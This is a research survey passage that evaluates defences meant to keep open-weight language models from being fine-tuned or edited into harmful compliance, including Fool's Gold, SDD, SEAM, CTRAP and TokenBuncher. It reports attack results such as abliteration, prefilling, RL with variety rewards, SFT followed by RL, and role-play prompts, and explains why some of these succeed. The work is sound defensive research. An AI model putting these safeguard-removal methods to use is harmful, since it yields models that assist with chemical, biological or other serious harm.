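Reward Neutralization and TokenBuncher are meant to stop an attacker from training the refusals away. Other defences let the attacker remove the refusals but try to make the resulting model useless, either by making its answers wrong or by leaving it unable to answer anything well.

False answers protect people only while the attacker can't tell they are false. Attackers can easily recognise a broken model, so breaking it helps only if every practical way of removing the refusals also breaks the model.

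### False answers behind the refusal

At Microsoft, Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained eight open-weight models to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to give confident, detailed and wrong answers once somebody had removed the refusals. The main attack in the study is abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal activity behind refusals and needs no further training. The defence has three stages:

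1. The defender attacks a copy of the model and collects its answers to hazardous requests about chemistry and biology. The attacked copy rewrites each answer so that one critical element is wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps, and the rest stays the same.
2. The model learns to give these false answers while the training program simulates the attack. The same training run also teaches the model, without the simulated attack, to keep its original refusals and to answer harmless prompts as before.
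3. The defender attacks the trained model, samples 16 answers to each prompt, and uses DPO to make flawed answers more likely than usable ones. This stage can run for up to eight rounds.

The simulated attack in the second stage trains the model to give false answers after an attack but not before. Russinovich tested this separately by training Qwen3-14B to open its answers with a harmless marker phrase. When training included the simulated attack, the marker's probability rose from 0.55% before a real attack to 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, it fell from 78.31% to 0.14%.

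A judge model (GPT-4.1) checked three to seven critical elements of each answer for a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail. The table shows how often it found one after abliteration, on requests that the models had not trained on. The last column shows the apparent quality of answers to 50 StrongREJECT requests, rated from 0 to 1 by that benchmark's own scorer.

| Model | Fatally flawed answers (%), undefended → defended | Apparent quality, undefended → defended |
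|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 → 89.9 | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8 → 85.7 | 0.98 → 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 → 72.6 | 0.89 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9 → 65.4 | 0.97 → 0.84 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 → 61.7 | 0.99 → 0.82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 → 51.1 | 0.84 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 → 50.8 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 → 20.2 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

Seven of the eight models passed the 40% threshold that Russinovich had set in advance, and Qwen3.5-9B failed. Apparent quality fell much less than correctness. It even rose for Qwen3.5-27B, so an attacker who looked only at the quality score would prefer the defended version of that model.

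The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. An expert who did not know the judge's verdicts confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws the judge had found, but also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers the judge had passed. Correcting for both kinds of error roughly halves the improvement from the defence. After this correction, undefended models are also wrong more often than the table shows, so some of the protection exists without the defence.

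### What the attacker's scorer can check

The success of an RL attack on such a model depends on whether the scorer can distinguish true answers from false ones. Suppose the model gives one refusal, one correct answer and two falsified ones. A scorer that rates tone and detail might give them rewards of 0, 9, 9 and 9. The GRPO advantages are −1.73 for the refusal and +0.58 for each answer, so training makes the model more compliant but does not favour the correct answer over the false ones. If the scorer could verify the content and gave the false answers 0, the correct answer would have an advantage of +1.73 and the other three responses −0.58.

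Fool's Gold therefore also withholds a signal from the attacker, because the rewards still separate compliance from refusal but are the same for true and false answers.

Common scorers seem unable to tell when an answer has been falsified. FORTRESS, a benchmark of expert-written requests about weapons, scores each answer against a list of points it should cover. Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost any credit. The scorer that Feng and colleagues used in their RL attacks is a small classifier trained on safe and unsafe answers, so it has even less basis for judging whether a procedure works. Their larger judge model had instructions to check whether an answer was feasible in the real world, but it could do so only from its own knowledge.

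Russinovich also attacked the defended Qwen3-14B with GRPO, using a reward for compliance. On requests outside the defence's training set, 62.5% of the answers had fatal flaws after an attack with LoRA and 53.0% after an attack on all the parameters, compared with less than 9% for undefended models. Despite these flaws, the model attacked on all its parameters earned a higher reward than the undefended reference.

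Russinovich concludes that this kind of RL entrenches the false answers, but the rates of false answers are well below the 89.9% measured after abliteration. When a user got past the refusals with a prompt alone, 18.6% of the defended model's answers were fatally flawed, about the same as for the original model. How often the model gives false answers probably depends on how closely an attack resembles the one simulated in training, and RL seems to resemble it only in part.

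A second RL attack added a reward for agreement between sampled answers, on the theory that true values recur more often than invented ones. It lowered the rate of fatal flaws to 32.1%, still above the undefended model's roughly 10%. But the agreement reward stayed close to zero throughout, so this was a weak test of the idea, and something else may have caused the improvement.

An attacker can benefit from sampling many answers and taking a majority vote. With 64 answers per request, this recovered a fully correct procedure for 15 of 24 requests on Qwen3.5-27B, but for only two of 24 on Qwen3-14B. The difference depends on whether the false answers agree. If each contains a different wrong value, the true one wins the vote. The training is meant to prevent this by making the model give the same wrong value every time, which largely worked on Qwen3-14B. In a larger test on that model, an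 attacker who trusted only clear majorities accepted 15 procedures, ten of which contained a falsified critical element.

Verification changes the result more. An attacker of Qwen3-14B who could check half of the critical elements got a fully correct procedure for 16.1% of requests, and one who could check all of them got it for 41.7%. Full checking failed on the remaining requests because about a fifth of the critical values never appeared correctly in any of the 64 answers.

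How hard it is to verify an answer depends on the field. An attacker can run a program to see whether it works, but testing a chemical procedure takes materials and time and carries some personal risk. False answers therefore suit chemistry and biology, where Russinovich developed the method, better than cybercrime, one of the two domains in Cao's experiments. They offer little protection against propaganda or fraud, because a persuasive text has no critical values to falsify. The defence made almost no difference on requests for persuasive text.

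An attacker can also use information from outside the model. Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on another model's answers without checking whether they were true. It then stated 38.0% of critical elements correctly, up from 16.3%, compared with 52.6% for an attacked model that had never had the defence. When he used deliberately false versions of the same answers, the share stayed at about 15%. Harmless training data did not restore the correct values either. The rate of fatal flaws fell from 83.4% to 42.4%, but only because the model left out values it had previously got wrong.

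The defence is strongest against an attacker who has one model and no other source. Fewer attackers are in that position if a comparable undefended model is available, and the protection disappears if the developer has already published the model's original version.

### Irrelevant answers to harmful requests

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose Self-Degraded Defense (*SDD*), which is easier to notice. It uses SFT to train the model to answer harmful requests with well-written text about something else. Asked how to kill someone, the model might explain how to make coffee. The released model is supposed to be safe because its answers are irrelevant, and an attacker who trains it to give relevant ones is supposed to damage its general ability.

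The argument for the second part is that harmful fine-tuning makes a harmful answer y_c to a harmful prompt x more likely relative to the model's original answer y_o. If y_o is a refusal, the model loses its tendency to refuse. Chen and colleagues argue that if y_o is a good explanation of something harmless, the model loses its ability to write good explanations.

This step is doubtful. The attack makes coffee instructions a less likely answer to a question about killing, but they may remain just as likely an answer to a question about coffee. To support the argument, Chen and colleagues prove that general ability falls under some settings of a simplified model, but they do not prove that training on irrelevant answers produces those settings. The case for SDD therefore depends on experiments, which concern fine-tuning on given harmful answers.

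Under RL, a scorer given both the question and the answer could easily detect that coffee instructions are irrelevant. It would probably give them a low reward, as it would a refusal, so a single relevant answer would stand out. Feng and colleagues did not include SDD in their RL tests, so its behaviour there is unknown.

### Models that break when attacked

SEAM, short for self-destructive language model, links harmful training to general ability more directly. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compare two gradients. One, g_a, shows how the model's error on example harmful answers changes with its parameters, and the other, g_b, does the same for ordinary answers. SFT moves the parameters a small step η against g_a. The error on ordinary answers then changes by approximately

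−η · (g_a · g_b)

SEAM trains the model until the gradients of its error on harmful answers and on ordinary answers point in opposing directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each step of harmful training raises the error on ordinary answers. If the product were positive, harmful training would improve ordinary answers too. For example, if both gradients have length 2, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, and the learning rate is 0.01, one step lowers the error on harmful answers by 0.04 and raises the error on ordinary ones by 0.02.

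A short attack might end before the damage adds up. SEAM therefore also trains the model to be worse at producing the harmful examples, so the attacker needs more steps. A third part of the training preserves the model's refusals.

In tests on Llama2-7b, an older model, the defence worked as intended against SFT. Wang and colleagues tried 11 attacks of different strengths. They counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score (0–100%) rose above 10% while its average on four general tests stayed above 30%, and no attack met both conditions. The strongest attacks lowered the general average from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

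An attacker would notice this damage after reading a few answers, because a collapsed model produces strings of disconnected words. An automatic scorer might not detect it. Some collapsed models still got high harmfulness scores for answers that contained no information, because the classifier reacted to something other than meaning.

CTRAP (2025) sets a similar trap. According to Feng and colleagues, it simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to collapse at that point, for instance by repeating a fixed meaningless token. The trap is meant to stay inactive during harmless fine-tuning.

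Both defences are designed for SFT attacks, and the gradient of an RL attack may point in a different direction. RL may also avoid the damage. If only some sampled answers are coherent, a scorer that gives the coherent ones higher scores will steer training away from collapse. SFT lacks this feedback because it trains on the same examples however badly the model is doing.

### How these defences fared against RL

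Feng and colleagues tested SEAM and CTRAP against RL, along with RepNoise and Booster, two defences that try to slow harmful SFT without breaking the model. RepNoise makes the model's internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise, so that they carry less information about how to continue that text. Booster trains the model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning improves its harmful answers as little as possible.

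The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. The attack used GRPO. The GSM8K scores and the share of safe prompts answered come from unattacked models. The safe prompts are from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous.

| Defence | HarmBench harmful score, before → after attack | WMDP-evil after attack | GSM8K, no attack | Safe prompts answered, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
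| None | 7.75 → 45.00 | 65.34 | 89.40 | 98.40 |
| RepNoise | 6.00 → 48.50 | 62.33 | 77.00 | 44.40 |
| Booster | 0.50 → 38.25 | 38.51 | 69.00 | 75.60 |
| SEAM | 9.75 → 42.50 | 53.33 | 36.40 | 59.60 |
| CTRAP | 1.00 → 34.50 | 53.40 | 60.20 | 80.00 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.00 → 0.75 | 7.96 | 87.60 | 96.00 |

RepNoise did not lower the harmful score, and SEAM lowered it by only 2.5 points. CTRAP did best of the four, but its model still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests. This partial protection also depended on the algorithm used in the attack. After an attack with PPO, the harmful scores were 43.00% for CTRAP and 47.25% for Booster, slightly higher than the undefended model's 42.75%.

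The models protected by SEAM and CTRAP did not collapse either. After the attack, both answered about 53% of the WMDP-evil questions correctly, far more than the undefended model did before being attacked. CTRAP did make the answers less useful. On HarmBench, the larger judge model rated them 6.04 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.04 for the undefended model. But this may not show that the trap worked, because the model had lost much of its ability before the attack.

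The most surprising results in the table are the losses in unattacked models. CTRAP lowered the GSM8K score by 29.2 points and SEAM by 53.0, even though a defence that breaks an attacked model should leave an unattacked one alone. RepNoise and Booster lowered it by 12.4 and 20.4 points.

TokenBuncher's developers ran these comparisons. They had an interest in the outcome and used the competing defences' default settings. Wang and colleagues tuned SEAM with Llama2-7b as their main model, and those settings may be too harsh for a Qwen model. More careful tuning might have reduced the damage done by all four defences. It is less likely that tuning alone would have stopped the RL attacks, because none of the four trains against the kind of update that RL makes.

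Wang and colleagues report much smaller losses. On Llama2-7b, SEAM lowered the average on the four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. It also reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest from 24% to 16%, whereas in the results on Qwen2.5-7B they rose from under 2% to about 40%. The choice of model and the choice of tests could each explain part of the gap. The four general tests are multiple-choice, so they might miss a loss in the ability to write out a long calculation. Wang and colleagues used GSM8K only after fine-tuning the models on it, when the scores were 18.8% without SEAM and 17.3% with it. An independent team would need to run both sets of tests on the same models to explain the gap.

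### When the damage reaches legitimate users

These defences can also affect people who never attack the model. With SDD, the released model may give a fluent answer about coffee to someone whose harmless question resembles a harmful one. Such an answer is more confusing than a refusal and doesn't tell them that the model has declined to help.

A defence that breaks the attacked model might also break one fine-tuned for an honest purpose, since a company's data may touch on dangerous subjects or contain some harmful text by accident. There is fairly good evidence that SEAM avoids this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts, and its general ability did not fall. Its general ability also held steady when they mixed harmful examples into ordinary data, up to a fifth of the total. In those mixed tests its harmfulness score stayed below 10%, while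 the undefended model's rose to 76.6%.

Fool's Gold lacks the equivalent test. Russinovich fine-tuned the model on harmless data, but only after removing the refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and whether it would also bring out the false answers is unclear. If it did, a hospital or laboratory that fine-tuned the model could get confident errors without doing anything wrong.

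Before any attack, the falsehoods stayed mostly hidden. In a test of 1,200 questions about laboratory protocols, the share of correct answers fell by about one percentage point on average. But the modified gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values four to five points more often than the original, so some of its users would get false information in ordinary work. Some models also refused harmless requests more often. The largest increase was 9.2 points, on Qwen3.5-27B, just under Russinovich's limit of 10.

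The people most exposed are those who download a modified model from someone else. Many have no harmful purpose and want a model that refuses less, for fiction or frank medical questions. The corruption also extends beyond the subjects the defence trained on. On 200 prompts about other kinds of harm, 41% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers were fatally flawed after the attack, compared with 8% of the undefended model's.

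A wrong procedure can also be more dangerous than a correct one. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models could have increased the danger, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Such answers could harm neighbours as well as the person following the instructions.

Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says that a release would need a notice warning that altered versions may confidently give false answers. Attackers would see the notice too, but they still wouldn't know which answers were false. The notice might not reach innocent users, because anyone who shares a modified copy can leave it out.

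## What happens when the attacker adapts

In most experiments so far, the attacker ran a standard attack without adapting it to the defence. A real attacker can study the released model first, then change the prompts, the reward or the whole training method. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks matter most for open-weight models, because the publisher cannot respond with an update.

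Domenic Rosati and colleagues, who also developed RepNoise, proposed four conditions that a lasting defence against harmful fine-tuning should meet:

- Resistance: the model never becomes harmful under attack, or does so only after the attacker has trained it for some minimum number of steps.
- Stability: the model still does well on harmless tasks.
- Generalisation: the model also resists attacks that use harmful prompts the defender did not train on.
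- Trainability: legitimate users can still fine-tune the model at about the usual rate. This condition is optional.

Rosati and colleagues also suggested two thresholds for resistance. The strict one requires the attacked model to be no more harmful than the original safety-trained model was before any attack. The lenient one requires only that it be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, and they would not call that a real defence.

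TokenBuncher does fairly well on stability and trainability. The three main models defended with it answered only 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest than the originals. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a defended model with DPO on 10,000 preference comparisons, then attacked it with RL. Its harmful scores after the attack were 0.00% on HarmBench and 0.32% on StrongREJECT. Resistance and generalisation are harder to judge, and testing them requires adaptive attacks. Cao ran none on Reward Neutralization, so the results below concern TokenBuncher.

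### Searching harder with the same reward

An attacker who expects harmful answers to be rare can search harder for them. Feng and colleagues tried this in three ways on the defended Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO. The table shows the percentage harmful score after each attack, with a range where they tested several versions.

| Change to the attack | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.32 |
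| More random sampling | 0.75–1.75 | 0.64–3.12 |
| Larger groups of answers | 1.25–1.50 | 0.96–1.60 |
| Two to five times as many steps | 1.25 | 1.92 |

More random sampling gives unlikely tokens a better chance of appearing. This raised the harmfulness scores a little, but at the most random setting they fell back and stray characters began to appear in the answers.

Larger groups make GRPO react more strongly to a single unusual answer. But the team had limited memory and kept the total number of answers per step the same, so larger groups meant fewer prompts, and the attacker was no more likely to sample a rare harmful answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can sample more answers in total.

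The longest attack ran for 500 steps, or 64,000 answers, and the harmful scores were the same at the end as after 200 steps. *A Few Steps Further* repeats a recommendation from research on image classifiers to check that doubling an attack's length does not make it more successful. TokenBuncher passes this check against RL attacks.

The longer attack even made the model less useful to a criminal. A larger language model rated the usefulness of the defended model's HarmBench answers at an average of 0.97 out of 10 before the attack and 0.03 after 500 steps. An average of 0.03 over 400 answers is about 12 points in total, so the five answers that the classifier marked unsafe were probably close to worthless.

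Two more attacks hide the harmful training, a tactic that would matter most to a company that hosts fine-tuning. In one, a tenth of the data was harmful prompts and the rest was school mathematics problems. The harmful scores were 0.25% on HarmBench and 0.00% on StrongREJECT. In the other, the attacker rewarded harmful answers only when the prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. The scores were 0.25% on HarmBench and 0.64% on StrongREJECT.

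Feng and colleagues write that TokenBuncher identifies the harmful data despite the mixing, but it consists only of changes made to the weights beforehand, so it cannot identify data. A simpler explanation is that mixing weakens the attack. The mathematics problems produce real differences in reward and so supply most of the gradient, and AdamW then amplifies the faint gradient from the harmful prompts less. The team also gives no scores for an undefended model under these two attacks, so it is hard to tell how much the defence contributed.

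### Prompts the defender did not expect

The attacks so far used harmful prompts much like those in the defender's training set. To test generalisation, the team took prompts from SORRY-Bench, another public collection of harmful requests, and sorted them by how far they departed from the defender's data. Attacks using plainly worded requests produced harmful scores of 1.75% on HarmBench and 0.00% on StrongREJECT. Those using requests full of slang, dialect and misspellings produced scores of 0.50% and 1.60%, respectively.

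Requests wrapped in role-play or invented scenarios were much more effective. After training on them, the model gave harmful answers to 13.50% of the HarmBench requests (54 of 400) and 14.06% of the StrongREJECT requests (44 of 313). The original Qwen model, with neither defence nor attack, scored 7.75% and 5.75%. TokenBuncher therefore fails the strict threshold. It probably passes the lenient one, since the standard attack made an undefended model far more harmful than this. However, the team did not report an undefended model's scores after training on the role-play prompts.

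The usefulness ratings show the same pattern. The attacked model averaged 5.32 out of 10 on HarmBench, compared with 4.20 for the original model before any attack and 9.04 for an undefended model after the standard attack. The attack therefore removed all the protection that TokenBuncher had added, along with some of the original safety training.

Training on role-play prompts also made the model more willing to answer the prompts in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which are mostly direct requests. The team's first design, which minimised entropy directly, failed in a similar way. The stock refusal had presumably not carried over to role-play prompts, so the model's responses to them still varied and some complied. RL could reinforce the compliant responses, and the compliance then carried over to other prompts even though the refusal had not.

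Feng and colleagues repaired the defense by adding a tenth of the role-play data to the defender's training set and training for another 100 steps. When they repeated the attack, the harmful scores fell to 0.50% and 0.00%. This suggests that the method can cover unusual formats if the defender thinks of them. The team argues that large developers can afford to collect a wider range of prompts. That is true, but an attacker chooses the format after the weights are public and needs only one that the developer missed.

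### Rewarding variety

TokenBuncher works by lowering entropy, so an obvious countermeasure for an attacker is to raise it again. Feng and colleagues simulated an attacker who rewards the model for varied answers as well as harmful ones.

This might work because it breaks ties between refusals. If the scorer rates four refusals as equally harmless, their rewards tie and the model learns nothing. But the model will have been slightly less certain of one refusal than of the others, and GRPO turns any difference, however small, into an advantage of the usual size. The attacker therefore gets a consistent signal without first having to find a harmful answer. Once the answers vary enough, some will be harmful, and the attacker can train on the original reward. TokenBuncher's own training uses the same kind of signal to make the model more certain.

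The team ran this attack on the 7B model with and without the Token Noiser, the component that scrambles the lower-ranked tokens. All figures are percentages measured after the attack.

| Test | Entropy reward only | Full TokenBuncher |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench harmful score | 44.75 | 0.20 |
| StrongREJECT harmful score | 71.88 | 1.60 |
| WMDP-evil accuracy | 39.16 | 6.60 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 87.80 | 58.40 |
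| MATH accuracy | 74.20 | 42.80 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 56.66 | 44.80 |

(One harmful answer in 400 is 0.25%, so the 0.20% is presumably a slip.)

Low entropy alone did not protect the model. Without the noise, the attacked model was almost as harmful as an undefended one, and it kept its mathematical ability. The theorem that updates vanish as entropy approaches zero did not help in practice, because the entropy was never quite zero and the attacker began by raising it.

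With the noise, the same attack failed. Making the answers more varied also made the scrambled tokens more likely, and the model began to produce nonsense. It lost about 29 points on GSM8K, compared with 19 under the standard attack.

The noise barely affected the harmful scores under the standard attack, so a developer might have dropped it as an unnecessary complication. But it was decisive against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Although this attacker had a signal to learn from, following it led to gibberish, and that protected the model. Describing TokenBuncher as a defence that denies RL a signal is therefore incomplete.

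It also means that the next adaptive attack to worry about would target the noise. In the tests described so far, the attacker searches harder, changes the prompts or tries to raise the entropy. None of these attacks was designed to defeat the Token Noiser, which turned out to be the part of the defense that mattered most.

### Imitation first, then RL

An attacker can also begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The theorem assumes that the model starts out giving almost always the same answer, and training on text the attacker supplies breaks that assumption.

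Low entropy may even make the first steps of SFT larger. For a single token of the attacker's example, the size of the SFT gradient with respect to the logits is the length of e_y − π, the difference from the theorem's proof. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to a refusal token and the example instead contains a token to which the model assigns almost no probability, this length is about 1.41, close to the maximum. The same low entropy that leaves RL little to learn from can therefore give SFT a nearly maximal gradient. After enough of these SFT steps, compliant answers are no longer rare, and RL can reinforce them. Razin and colleagues had seen the same effect in a harmless setting, where a short phase of SFT rescued stalled RL.

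Feng and colleagues tested the combination by training the defended model on harmful examples, saving copies along the way, and attacking each copy with 100 steps of RL. They plotted the harmful score against the average score on GSM8K and MATH. The attacker can make the model harmful again, but its mathematical ability falls in the process.

They also combined TokenBuncher with the part of SEAM that trains a model so that harmful SFT damages its general ability, leaving out the part that makes the model worse at producing harmful text. Even a very small amount of harmful SFT then lowered the model's mathematics scores substantially, and more SFT lowered them further. By the time the model was as harmful as an undefended one after RL, it had lost much of its ability.

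This is a reasonable fallback, but the comparison behind it is weak. The undefended model in the plot went through RL alone, while the defended ones went through SFT and RL. Some of the damage may come from SFT itself, which severely reduced an undefended model's mathematical ability in the team's comparison of the two attacks. Putting an undefended model through both stages would show how much of the damage comes from SFT.

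The size of the damage may also depend on the attacker's skill, since SFT barely affected the same Qwen model's accuracy in the study by Liu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues chose SFT settings that reduced the model's ability slowly, because harsher ones ruined it too quickly to plot, but they do not describe searching for the settings or examples that would best suit an attacker.

The model's loss of mathematical ability would also hinder an attacker who needs it to plan a complicated procedure much more than one who wants abusive messages or crude propaganda. Feng and colleagues concede that an attacker can still get harmful-sounding text by accepting a less capable model.

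The paper leaves SFT outside its main threat model on the grounds that RL is the more serious danger. A defence can reasonably address one attack at a time, but anyone who holds the open weights can use both. If attackers only have to collect a few examples first, the defence has not made the attack much harder.

### How other defences fared in tougher tests

Four studies from 2026 show what tends to happen when researchers attack tamper defences more forcefully. None of them tests TokenBuncher or Reward Neutralization, and their fine-tuning attacks train the model on given examples instead of using RL. But they are evidence about how far to trust developers' own results for their defences.

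*TamperBench* tests this most systematically, with 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of attack settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. A StrongREJECT scorer rated harmfulness from 0 to 1. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful, including five that already had a published defence.

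The benchmark also includes new implementations of seven defences that developers apply before release: Booster, SDD, RSN-Tune, CRL, CTRL, T-Vaccine and TAR. The researchers applied each to three models with about 8 billion parameters. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 10%, but the models were still harmful after the attacks. TAR, which trains a model to keep refusing after several steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

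A further experiment shows that a defence can do very well against the attack it was tuned for and still fail against a stronger version. The researchers weakened one of the attacks, then tuned two defences to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences ended with a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

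*TamperBench* also repeats an observation by Casper and colleagues that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Feng and colleagues varied their attack on TokenBuncher one setting at a time. Varying several settings together, as *TamperBench* does, would be a much harder test.

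*A Few Steps Further* tests six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four models against an attacker who keeps training. Each defended model underwent the same SFT attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 models between the start and the end, by an average of 0.372 on the 0–1 StrongREJECT scale. That count includes rises of any size, and the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. VAA, which gives extra weight in safety training to the examples the model handles worst, kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but that model started out much less capable than the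 original. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model became less capable.

The proposed explanation is that each defence is designed for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing keeps the protection in place once training has changed the model more than that. This may not apply to RL, which learns only from the model's own answers, and 500 steps of RL did not break TokenBuncher. But there is no reason to expect TokenBuncher to outlast the other defences under SFT.

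In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that involve no training. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusals. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The paper's main experiments were on SEAM and TAR. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after abliteration.

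| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM made almost no difference on two of the three benchmarks. TAR did better, but a second table in the paper lists 68% and 77% for TAR on AdvBench and HarmBench, so its advantage may be smaller than it looks here. TAR also lowered the unattacked model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.0% to 47.4%. In the attack success rates, a request counts as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. That overstates what a single edit achieves, although a much smaller search still recovered most of the success rate. Prefilling alone had only a modest effect on this model.

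Kuo and colleagues then trained models against a simulated edit. Adding this training to TAR cut abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails from 83% to 67%, and harmful fine-tuning's from 50.4% to 43.0%. This separate experiment also included RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, and none of the defences brought the model close to its level before the attack.

Weight edits of this kind don't use a reward, so denying the attacker a usable reward signal doesn't protect against them. TokenBuncher may also be vulnerable to prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening of the model's response. The defence trains mainly on the model's own refusals, which never contain such an opening.

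The fourth study is more encouraging. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence against long fine-tuning attacks that update all of a model's parameters. PATCHER first simulates many steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights. It then trains the model to give safe answers even with that change added. Simulating a long attack is slow, so PATCHER reuses each recorded change for many steps of defensive training.

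The mathematical argument concerns the gradient that the defender follows. Let T_train be the number of steps in the simulated attack and T_test the number in the real one, which is at least as long. The relative error σ in the defender's gradient satisfies approximately

σ ≤ η · (M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train))

Here η is the learning rate, and M₋, M₊ and G are constants that describe the shape of the harmful and safe losses. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one, which is the argument for simulating long attacks. The first term remains even when the lengths match, and it grows with the length of the real attack. The proof also assumes that the defender has the attacker's data.

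After an attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B with BeaverTails data, the attack success rates on three benchmarks were 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% with PATCHER, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% with ordinary safety training. The three other defences in the comparison, Vaccine, Booster and TAR, all did worse than PATCHER. PATCHER helped much less after an attack with a different dataset, lowering the rates from 76.1%, 25.2% and 71.1% to 71.4%, 15.7% and 57.3%. Simulating longer attacks evidently helps, but the protection still depends on what the attacker trains on, as it did for TokenBuncher.

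TAR's results also depended heavily on who tested it. It was the best of the five existing defences against fine-tuning in the experiments by Kuo and colleagues, but the worst in the PATCHER study, where attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time. The models, attacks and implementations all differed. Another team might not reproduce a ranking from a single team, including the one in which TokenBuncher comes first.

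### The parallel with obfuscated gradients

A similar problem arose with image classifiers. To make a classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker usually follows a gradient that shows how each pixel affects the result. Some defences stopped such attacks only by making this gradient useless. Slightly altered pictures could still fool the classifier, and attackers could find them in other ways. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described this in a 2018 paper on what they called obfuscated gradients. *A Few Steps Further* cites their paper for the lesson that robustness against one fixed attack often disappears when the attack changes.

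TokenBuncher partly fits this pattern, because it leaves most of the model's hazardous knowledge in place and makes one method of recovering it difficult. Attackers did better when they changed their method, either by rewarding variety (when there was no noise) or by starting with SFT.

Someone who can change a model's weights without limit can, in principle, turn it into any other model of the same design, including a harmful one. The flat results after 500 steps therefore show that this particular attack failed, but a different attack might succeed.

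But the two cases differ in the gradient itself. An obfuscated gradient hides a small change to the picture that would help the attacker. In a model with very low entropy, the average gradient of the attacker's reward really is small, and the attacker has to switch to a different objective to get a larger one. Other work from April 2026 also found that training can make a model resist later RL, so the effect need not be the result of a badly run attack.

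The Token Noiser draws random numbers only during the defender's training. By the time the attacker has the model, the noise is a fixed part of the weights, and repeated sampling won't remove it. Some image defences instead add fresh randomness each time the classifier runs, which an attacker can average out by running the classifier many times.

A failed attack on TokenBuncher damages the model, unlike a failed attack on an image classifier, which leaves the classifier unchanged. This is a setback for an attacker who has paid for a long training run, but they can go back to the original download and try something else.
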